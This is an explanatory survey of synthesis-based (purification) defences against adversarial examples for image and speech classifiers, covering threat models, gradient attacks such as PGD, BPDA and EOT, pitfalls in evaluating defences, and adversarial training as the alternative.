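# Synthesis-based defences against adversarial examples in images and speech, compared with adversarial training and input preprocessing

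## Adversarial examples and how a defence is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. Engineers have tried three broad ways of protecting image and speech models: training the model differently, putting each input through a fixed operation such as compression, and rebuilding each input with a generative model (a network that has learned to produce realistic images or speech) before passing it to the classifier. The last is a synthesis-based defence, which much of the literature calls purification. It is meant to remove the attacker's change. How well it scores depends on how much the attacker may change, what the attacker knows, and how errors are counted.

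### Two cases, and why small changes work

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the standard image example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and changed every pixel value by .007 on the input scale of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. That is the size of the smallest bit in an ordinary 8-bit image file. The picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labels it differently.

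In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network. For each of 100 recordings, they picked ten wrong transcriptions at random and searched for a quiet sound that, when added to the recording, would make DeepSpeech output exactly the chosen phrase. They succeeded every time. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, which they compare to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The same method made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences and output nothing for speech.

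Goodfellow and colleagues used simple arithmetic to argue that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of $n$ input values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$ raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. The score then rises by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, so the total change can grow with $n$ even though $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. A picture in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. With $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, the score moves by about 96$m$, as much as if the attacker had moved 96 values with average-sized weights across their full range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, typically moving the score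 by less than 2$m$ when the weights are equal in size, so a model can cope well with noise and still fail under attack.

Real networks are not linear, so the argument is weaker for them. In a direct test reported in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), an input and its adversarial version lay on different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation, though attacks based on it still work. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several rival explanations, including that ordinary training rewards features that predict the label well but can be flipped by a tiny change.

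Larger inputs seem to be easier to attack, whatever the mechanism. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, varying the number of pixels but not the content. They found that attacks were easier at higher resolution across many network designs, and that real image classes occupy much smaller regions than the usual geometric theories assume. They leave open whether the cause lies in the data and the geometry or in the networks.

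### The threat model

A claim of robustness means nothing until someone states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Researchers call this statement the threat model.

An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, while a targeted one wants a particular wrong answer. Which attack matters depends on the task. Carlini and Wagner consider untargeted attacks on transcription mostly uninteresting, since one misspelled word gains the attacker little. For speaker identification, *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) uses untargeted attacks because they succeed more easily and so should be harder to defend against.

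A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the model's error changes with each input value. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs, or build the attack on another model and hope that it carries over. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) reached 87% targeted success against a speech classifier without knowing its parameters or design. But attacks built on another model can fail completely. When Joshi and colleagues added a perturbation made for a different speaker model, at thirty times the largest usual budget, accuracy stayed at about 100%. Withstanding only such borrowed perturbations is therefore very weak evidence that a defence works. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the classifier but not the defence in front of it. An adaptive attack is one designed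 with knowledge of the defence too.

The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. Most work on images and much of the work on speech caps the change to any single value, in symbols

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation. The attacker may change every pixel or audio sample, each by up to $\varepsilon$. Two other measures also appear: $L_2$, the ordinary straight-line distance between the two inputs, and $L_0$, the number of pixels changed. On CIFAR-10 the most common budget is $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note. For speech, with the waveform scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the budgets of interest run from 0.0001 to 0.01. Joshi and colleagues went up to 0.2, but they treat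 anything above 0.01 as perceptible.

These numbers cannot be compared directly between images and speech. A cap of 8/255 is about 3% of a pixel's range. The same share of a waveform's range would be about 0.06, not far below the 0.1 that Joshi and colleagues call very perceptible. They reason that speech samples cluster around zero, so most of a recording is much quieter than its peaks and does little to mask the noise.

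Budgets are also hard to compare within one medium. A cap of 0.01 is 40 decibels below the peak of a recording that uses the full range, but only 14 decibels below the peak of a quiet one that peaks at 0.05. Audibility also depends on where the perturbation falls in time and frequency, since a loud sound hides softer ones near it. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, used this masking effect to hide their perturbations and confirmed with listeners that it worked. They also wrote that people could easily hear the earlier targeted attacks on speech recognition, the kind that Carlini and Wagner had described as nearly inaudible. On images, researchers allow budgets of 0.25 or 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because its pixels are almost all black or white and a person can still read the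 digit. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. A budget is best treated as a convention for comparing defences on the same data.

### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

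Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker finds which direction of change in each input value raises the loss, then moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. This is exactly the worst allowed perturbation for a simple linear classifier, but only an estimate for a deep network, because it relies on the slope of the loss at $x$ alone.

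Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the slope again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection that moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. On CIFAR-10 they used steps of 2 with a cap of 8, both out of 255, and took 20 steps in their hardest version. They started from random points inside the budget, up to 100,000 per image in one experiment, and the attack kept ending at nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. Speech papers often call the version that has a cap per sample and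 starts from the clean recording BIM (basic iterative method). A targeted attack steps in the opposite direction, to lower the loss for the wanted answer.

Speech recognisers usually convert the waveform into a table of frequencies over time before passing it to the network. The attacker therefore differentiates through both the network and this conversion to get the gradient with respect to the raw audio samples.

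The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant $c$ times a term that penalises failure to fool the model, and it searches for a good value of $c$. Because the attack has no fixed perturbation budget, accuracy under it should be reported with the size of the perturbations.

Joshi and colleagues' results for one undefended speaker identification model show how much the choice of attack matters. The step counts and decibels below are converted from their budgets.

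| Cap on each sample | In steps of 16-bit audio | Below full scale | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | – | – | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.0001 | about 3 | 80 dB | 98.0% | 88.0% |
| 0.001 | about 33 | 60 dB | 91.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | about 328 | 40 dB | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | about 3,277 | 20 dB | 85.6% | 0.0% |

Someone who tested this model with FGSM alone would conclude that it hardly needs a defence.

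### The tasks and their scores

Five tasks recur in the work on these defences.

| Task | What the model returns | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | one label from a fixed list | accuracy |
| Spoken-command recognition | one word from a short list | accuracy |
| Speech recognition | a full transcript | word error rate, lower is better |
| Speaker identification | one of the enrolled speakers | accuracy |
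| Speaker verification | yes or no to a claimed identity | equal error rate, lower is better |

Word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Because insertions count, it can exceed 100%. Targeted attacks on a recogniser are also scored by success rate. Carlini and Wagner count a success only when the output matches the target phrase exactly, so a defence that changes one letter of the attacker's sentence would reduce the success rate to zero but still leave the user with the wrong transcript. WER against the spoken words is therefore a better measure of what a defence recovers.

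A speaker verifier accepts a claimed identity if a similarity score passes a threshold. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, and random guessing gives 50%. Joshi and colleagues measured an EER of 2.20% for their undefended verifier on clean speech, 48.89% under BIM at a cap of 0.0001, and 50% at 0.001. Their identification model still named the right speaker 88% of the time at the smaller cap. The two tests used different recordings, so the difference is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that a result on one speaker task holds for the other.

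### Three families of defence, and the idea behind rebuilding

The first family changes the classifier. Its main member is adversarial training, which makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. The second transforms the input with something fixed and simple, such as JPEG or MP3 compression, a median filter or added noise, and the third is the synthesis-based defence. Joshi and colleagues put the last two together as pre-processing, and the line between them can blur, but a generative model carries learned knowledge of what clean data look like and a median filter does not. Neither needs to see adversarial examples in advance. (Detectors, which reject suspicious inputs instead of repairing them, are a separate line of work.)

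The case for rebuilding inputs starts from the claim that natural images lie on or near a thin surface, called a manifold, inside the space of all possible images. Almost every possible arrangement of 3,072 pixel values looks like static, and photographs of cats vary in far fewer ways. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of each CIFAR-10 class with two methods and got about 10 and about 20, though the second method tends to underestimate. The set of inputs that a standard network confidently assigns to one class had about 3,060 dimensions by the first method. They argue that this is why an image of a dog always has a nearby input that the network classifies as a cat.

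Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an image on the surface. Part of $\delta$ runs along the surface and part points away from it. A generative model that returns the point on the surface nearest to its input removes the part pointing away and keeps the part along the surface. If $\delta$ pointed in a random direction, the part along a 20-dimensional surface would account for 20/3,072 of its squared length on average, or less than 1%. *ZeroPur* (2024) likewise describes purification as moving an input back to the surface of natural images.

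Attackers do not choose directions at random, though, so the directions of their perturbations have to be measured. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) approximates the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. The paper reports that perturbations are roughly perpendicular to that surface on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is good support for the idea, although the surface was one network's approximation. Joshi and colleagues assume that the idea also holds for speech.

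The main caveat comes from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), which shows that although ordinary adversarial examples leave the surface of natural data, others can be constructed to stay on it. A perfect projection onto that surface would pass those to the classifier unchanged. If the model used for projection misses some of the natural variation, it will also remove details the classifier needs.

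### Why one number is not enough

That second problem shows up only on unattacked inputs, so every defence needs at least two scores. Clean accuracy is measured on unattacked inputs with the defence switched on, and robust accuracy on attacked inputs under a stated attack and budget. Neither is enough alone. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up giving every input the same label, which no perturbation can change but which makes the network useless. Their large CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, while an adversarially trained one had 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy.

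Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no perturbation within the budget causes a wrong answer. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs the model still gets right. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might cause more errors. The 45.8% above was measured with 20 steps of PGD. The same network scored 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 56.1% against FGSM.

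The definition also provides a check on published figures. The attacker is always allowed to leave the input unchanged, so true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Joshi and colleagues trained a speaker model against FGSM with a cap of 0.1 and measured 96.1% accuracy under that attack but only 46.4% on clean speech. The model had overfitted to FGSM's perturbations. Under BIM, it scored 37.5% at a cap of 0.1 and 22.2% at 0.01. The larger cap allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so the model's true robust accuracy at 0.1 is at most 22.2%.

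## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, so a high figure can come from a strong defence or a weak attack. A generative model in front of the classifier makes a weak attack more likely because it can cause gradient masking, where the gradients the attacker computes no longer lead to adversarial examples that still exist within the budget. The usual attack programs then fail, so much of the work of testing a synthesis-based defence is ruling out gradient masking.

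### The order of the tests

The easiest test is to attack the classifier alone and then pass the adversarial examples through the defence. If they still fool the classifier, the defence has failed. If they don't, the tester has learned very little, because the attack was not designed to get past the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined an image defence whose inventors had run only this test. The defence keeps the largest components of an image's discrete cosine transform, the frequency breakdown that JPEG also uses, and rebuilds the image from them. The inventors claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST against changes to 55 pixels. Every operation in the rebuilding step has a gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the rebuilding step and the classifier together. It succeeded with a median of 14.8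 changed pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

A defence should be tested together with its classifier, as one function. If $m$ is the defence and $g$ the classifier, the attacker raises the loss of $g(m(x'))$ instead of $g(x')$, where $x'$ is the perturbed input. This is a full-gradient attack when the attacker computes exact gradients through both. A successful attack refutes the claimed robustness at that perturbation budget, but an attack can fail either because the defence is strong or because the attack was badly set up. Joshi and colleagues excluded attacks on the classifier alone from their speech study, arguing that such attacks make a defence look stronger than it is.

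Next, the tester varies the attack's settings. Tramèr and colleagues show how much this can matter, using a CIFAR-10 defence that combines several networks trained to give diverse predictions. Its inventors had reported about 48% robust accuracy against a ten-step attack with a cap of 0.01. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
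| original settings | 48% |
| steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| three attempts per image | 7% |
| a different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| several attempts with that attack | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no difference, which showed that it had converged but not that other attacks would fail. The attack that finally broke the defence starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the classifier's decision boundary towards it.

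Varying the perturbation budget tests the attack more than the defence. Adversarial examples certainly exist at a large enough budget, so an attack that cannot find them there is faulty, and its results at small budgets are weak evidence about the defence.

### No useful gradient: BPDA

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced failed gradient attacks to three causes: the defence has no useful gradient, its output is random, or its computation is so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

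A missing gradient can mislead a tester. Suppose a defence rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 0.25, and the classifier's score is the rounded value minus 0.625. The classifier answers "1" when the score is at least zero and "0" otherwise. The input 0.60 rounds to 0.50, so the classifier correctly answers "0". The attacker may change the input by up to 0.05. Everything between 0.375 and 0.625 rounds to 0.50, so the exact gradient at 0.60 is zero and an attack that follows it never moves the input. A careless tester would count this input as robust, even though changing it to 0.65 makes it round to 0.75 and the classifier answer "1".

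The attacker can instead run the real rounding forwards but compute the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. The score rises with the rounded value, so this gradient is positive and the attacker raises the input to 0.65. That rounds to 0.75, and the answer flips to "1". The classifier switches at an input of 0.625 with or without rounding, so the defence made the true gradient zero here without adding any robustness.

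This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. For a defence whose output stays close to its input, the simplest version is

$$\nabla_x\, g(m(x)) \approx \nabla_v\, g(v)\big|_{v=m(x)} .$$

The attacker evaluates the classifier's gradient at the rebuilt input and applies it to the original input, which treats the defence as the identity function when computing the gradient. Any other differentiable function that resembles the defence can be used instead. The attack often needs more steps because these gradients are approximate. The attacker still has to use the real defence in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in both passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

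A failed BPDA attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed full-gradient attack, because BPDA's substitute function may approximate the defence poorly. If a purifier is differentiable, a tester should run both attacks. Joshi and colleagues ran both on their autoencoder and vocoder, but used only BPDA on their GAN-based defence, which they treated as non-differentiable.

### A random defence: EOT

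Many purifiers add noise or draw random numbers, so the same image comes out differently each time. A gradient computed for one draw can point in the wrong direction for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over $n$ draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$ before each step:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y),$$

where $f_r$ is the defended classifier under draw $r$.

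ME-Net, which Tramèr and colleagues also re-tested, resembles synthesis-based defences. It deletes a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image by matrix completion. Its inventors had tested it using BPDA with many restarts but had not averaged over the random deletions. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the reported 35% robust accuracy at a cap of 8/255, then averaged each gradient over 40 random deletions and got 15%. A version that also used adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. This is probably because the inventors trained against the weak attack. Two other combinations that the surveys cover had similar results, so anyone who adds adversarial training to a purifier should compare the result with adversarial training alone.

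The attacker has to average gradients within each step of the attack. One defence mixes each input with other images, and its original evaluation instead averaged the finished perturbations from several separate PGD runs, which gave about 57% robust accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues took gradients through the whole mixing step, robust accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same model without the defence.

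### A long computation: checkpoints

A diffusion purifier adds noise to an image and then removes it in small steps, calling its network dozens of times. Computing an exact gradient normally requires storing the intermediate results of every call, which can exceed the available memory. The 2022 paper that introduced DiffPure, a well-known purifier of this type, tested it with an attack that estimates the gradient using the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards and needs little memory. According to *ADBM* (2024), later work found this attack to be flawed.

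Gradient checkpointing computes the exact gradient using less memory but more time. Suppose a purifier takes 100 steps. The attacker stores the image after every tenth step and discards the rest. During the backward pass, the attacker reruns ten steps at a time from the nearest stored image, using the same random numbers as before, and differentiates through them. Memory then has to hold the network's intermediate results for ten steps instead of 100, and the extra work is roughly one more forward run. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a method that computes exact gradients with memory that does not grow with the number of purification steps.

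A good test needs enough attack steps and EOT samples as well as an exact gradient. *ADBM* criticises an earlier evaluation that used checkpointing for having too few of one or the other. A thorough test takes a lot of computation. With 200 attack steps and 20 samples per step, a tester differentiates through the purifier 4,000 times for one image. If the purifier has 100 steps, that makes 400,000 forward calls to its network before any recomputation. Even so, Athalye and colleagues object to any artificial limit on the attacker's computing power, because a defence is no more robust if it merely takes ten times as long to attack.

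Besides using a lot of memory, long computations can make the exact gradient shrink to almost nothing or explode. PixelDefend rebuilds images with a model that predicts them pixel by pixel. Its inventors reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks through the whole defence, partly because of vanishing gradients. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid the long gradient calculation and reduced accuracy to 9%. They also describe another method, reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches only among images that the purifier would leave unchanged, so there is no need to differentiate through the purifier.

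### What two surveys found

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. They found that seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. They broke six of these completely and one partly, each under the threat model of its own paper. The partly broken defence was Defense-GAN, against which their attack succeeded on 45% of inputs. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training.

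By 2020, nearly every paper proposing a defence included an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from the leading conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and still broke all of them with existing techniques. Most of the original evaluations had included an adaptive attack, but it was often copied from an earlier break and not adjusted for the new defence. Several of the original attacks failed because increasing their loss did not bring the attacker closer to a wrong answer.

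One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked protects speech recognition. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and rejects the recording if the result does not match the start of the full transcript. The team optimised the perturbation for both transcripts at once and succeeded every time. The median cap they needed on the perturbation rose only from 41 to 46 steps of 16-bit audio, or from about 0.00125 to 0.0014 on a scale from −1 to 1.

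Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, and they say explicitly that some of the techniques may have merit. A few kept part of their robustness. The surveys are better evidence about testing than about any family of defences. They show that competent researchers, working in good faith and often using adaptive attacks, repeatedly overestimated their own defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle of proposals and breaks.

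### AutoAttack and its blind spot

Tuning an attack to each defence takes skill, and a defence's inventors have little reason to do it well. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with large steps and, at set points, halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, then continue from the best point so far. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. Square Attack makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help the attack, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

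The two PGD versions use different losses because the usual one, cross-entropy, can mask gradients by itself. When a model is almost certain of the right answer, the gradient of cross-entropy is so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative uses the scores that the model gives to the classes before turning them into probabilities:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}} .$$

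Here $s_{\text{right}}$ is the score of the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the best score among the other classes, and $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{third}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 makes a model look far more certain but leaves this ratio unchanged. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy and 0.00% when it used the ratio. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the ratio.

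Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for all but one of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. They call AutoAttack a minimal test, not the ultimate attack.

AutoAttack had to be changed for randomised defences. The modified version averages each gradient over 20 draws and scores the results over five runs. It omits FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight change in the defence makes them fail. On one randomised model, accuracy was 63% under FAB and 12% under PGD. Square Attack and the automatic step size both depend on comparing losses, and with a random defence a loss may look better only because of a lucky draw. Running the standard AutoAttack on a random purifier is therefore likely to overstate the purifier's robustness.

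The adapted version did well in Croce and Hein's own tests, but AutoAttack has been less effective against diffusion purifiers. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that it succeeds less often than plain PGD with EOT, with one purifier keeping 79.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.3% under PGD with EOT. The choice of attack can also change which family of defence looks better. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) finds that adversarial training does better under PGD with EOT, while purification does better under AutoAttack. A fair comparison runs both attacks on both defences and uses the lower accuracy for each defence.

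Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the worst result across attacks for each image. If one attack succeeds on half of the images and another succeeds on the other half, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on every image.

### Scoring a defence that changes its answer

With a random defence, "the classifier got it right" is ambiguous. Suppose that on one attacked image the defended classifier is right in 60% of runs, independently each time. The scoring rule then decides almost everything:

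| Rule | Chance that the image counts as correct |
|---|---|
| one run | 60% |
| majority vote of 11 runs | 75% |
| right in all 11 runs | 0.4% |
| right in at least one of 11 runs | over 99.99% |

To show that their attacks did not depend on luck, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, which is a version of the rule most generous to the defence. One defence, which resizes and pads images at random, still had 0% accuracy. Croce and Hein instead averaged the results of five single runs.

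The right scoring rule depends on how people will use the system. A single run is appropriate if the attacker gets one attempt. A majority vote is reasonable only if the deployed system takes one, which multiplies the computation per input, and the attack should then target the vote. If an attacker can submit the same file repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, as with a speaker verifier that lets callers try again, the right score is the worst of many runs. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised classifier that was wrong on unattacked inputs in 5% to 10% of runs. If runs are independent, ten submissions of an unchanged input produce at least one error with a probability of 40% to 65%.

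A deeper disagreement is over whether the attacker may know the random numbers a defence draws. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know their distribution but not their values. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, used the same random numbers in the attack and the test. This reduced a diffusion purifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 23.7%, compared with 71.9% under PGD and 59.3% under PGD with EOT. They regard the difference as gradient masking. In their view, EOT optimises the attack against an average of many purifiers, but the test uses only one, so the attack is much like one transferred from another model. The EOT perturbations had a correlation of only 0.17 with those made for the random numbers actually drawn.

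That argument goes a little too far. Let $c(\delta,r)$ be 1 if the classifier is right under perturbation $\delta$ and draw $r$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\min_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[c(\delta,r)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_r\big[\min_\delta\, c(\delta,r)\big].$$

An attacker who must choose an input before the purifier draws its random numbers can never do better than one who chooses afterwards. The purifier's true robust accuracy is therefore at least as high with fresh randomness as with known randomness, but the measurements give only upper limits, 59.3% and 23.7% respectively. Some of the gap may be real protection for a system that draws fresh numbers after the input arrives, but how much is unknown. The 23.7% figure is the relevant one for a product that ships with a fixed random seed.

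### Warning signs in a paper

A reader can often spot a weak test without running any code.

- Robust accuracy stays well above chance at a huge budget. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a cap of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do much better than 10% on ten equally common classes. The inventors of one defence reported nearly 40% there and took their falling curve as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found numerically unstable logarithms in the code, removed them, and brought accuracy at a cap of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.
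- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones claimed 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but perturbations borrowed from another model reduced it to 67%. BPDA reduced it to 30%.
- One large step works better than many small ones, or random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack missed. In the rounding example, a random change within the budget flips the answer a quarter of the time, while the exact gradient never does.
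- The adaptive attack does hardly any better than one that ignores the defence. It probably does not fit the defence.
- PGD ran for only ten or twenty steps, from one starting point, with no curve to show that more steps would change nothing.
- The defence is random and the paper either does not mention EOT or does not give the number of samples per step. For a diffusion purifier, the paper should also state whether the gradient was exact, because an adjoint or other approximate gradient can make the defence look stronger than it is.

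## The alternatives: adversarial training and simple preprocessing

Adversarial training and simple preprocessing both protect a classifier without a generative model at test time. Adversarial training retrains the classifier on adversarial examples, while preprocessing can be as simple as applying JPEG compression to the input. A synthesis-based defence is worth the extra computation only if it does better than these. Adversarial training is the stronger alternative on images, and it has improved a great deal since 2017, largely because researchers now use generative models to produce extra training images.

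### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the average loss small after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If the loss on an input is small for every perturbation in $S$, no attack within the budget can succeed on that input. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses the best perturbation that PGD finds. One round goes as follows:

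1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Run PGD against the network as it currently stands. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 with a cap of 8/255.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the correct labels.
5. Change the parameters slightly to reduce that loss, and take the next batch.

Step 5 treats the perturbations as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact. Under those conditions, a small step that lowers the loss at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks meet neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

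Training takes a lot of compute because the attack has to start afresh for every batch. A ten-step attack, now common on CIFAR-10, adds ten forward and ten backward passes to each update. Suppose that running the network forwards, carrying the gradient back to the pixels, and computing the parameter gradients each take one unit of compute. An ordinary update then takes 3 units. An attack step takes 2, because it needs no parameter gradients, so ten attack steps and an update take 23 units, nearly eight times as much as an ordinary update. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the figure at nine times. Their recipe also trains on the clean images, which brings this rough count to 26 units.

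Robust networks also have to be larger, because their decision boundaries have to bend around a small box centred on each point, while an ordinary boundary can pass very close to some of the points it separates.

### Why clean accuracy falls

The usual argument is that some features of the data predict the label accurately but are easy to flip. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and the classifier takes 101 numbers as input. The first is +1 or −1 and matches the label 85% of the time. Each of the other 100 is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.3 when the label is +1 and −0.3 when it is −1. The average of these 100 numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time, and ordinary training will produce a classifier that relies on this average.

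An attacker who may change every number by 0.6 can move that average from around 0.3 to around −0.3, after which its sign is right only 0.1% of the time. The same attacker cannot flip the sign of the first number, so a classifier that uses only that number has 85% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. Adversarial training leads to something close to this classifier, which loses 15 points of clean accuracy because it ignores the fragile features.

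TRADES, a training loss that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, makes this price adjustable. It starts from the fact that a classifier can fail on an attacked image in two ways: it was already wrong on the clean image, or it was right and the attack changed its answer. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy, failed on 12.7% of images in the first way and 41.5% in the second. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term:

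$$L\big(f(x),y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\delta\in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's class probabilities, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the attack moves them. The first term penalises errors on the clean image. The second penalises changes in the probabilities under attack and does not use the label. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives ordinary training. When $\beta$ is very large, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to give every image the same probabilities, which makes the network stable but useless as a classifier. Recent CIFAR-10 work commonly uses $\beta = 5$.

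### Training on generated images

Adversarially trained networks overfit badly. After a while, accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall even though the training loss is still going down. More training images help, but collecting them is often impractical.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, produced the images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. They trained it only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In one version, they generated five million images, each of a specified class, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the highest-scoring fifth of each class. Training batches then mixed 30% real images with 70% generated ones. For larger sets, they kept every generated image and lowered the real share to about 20%.

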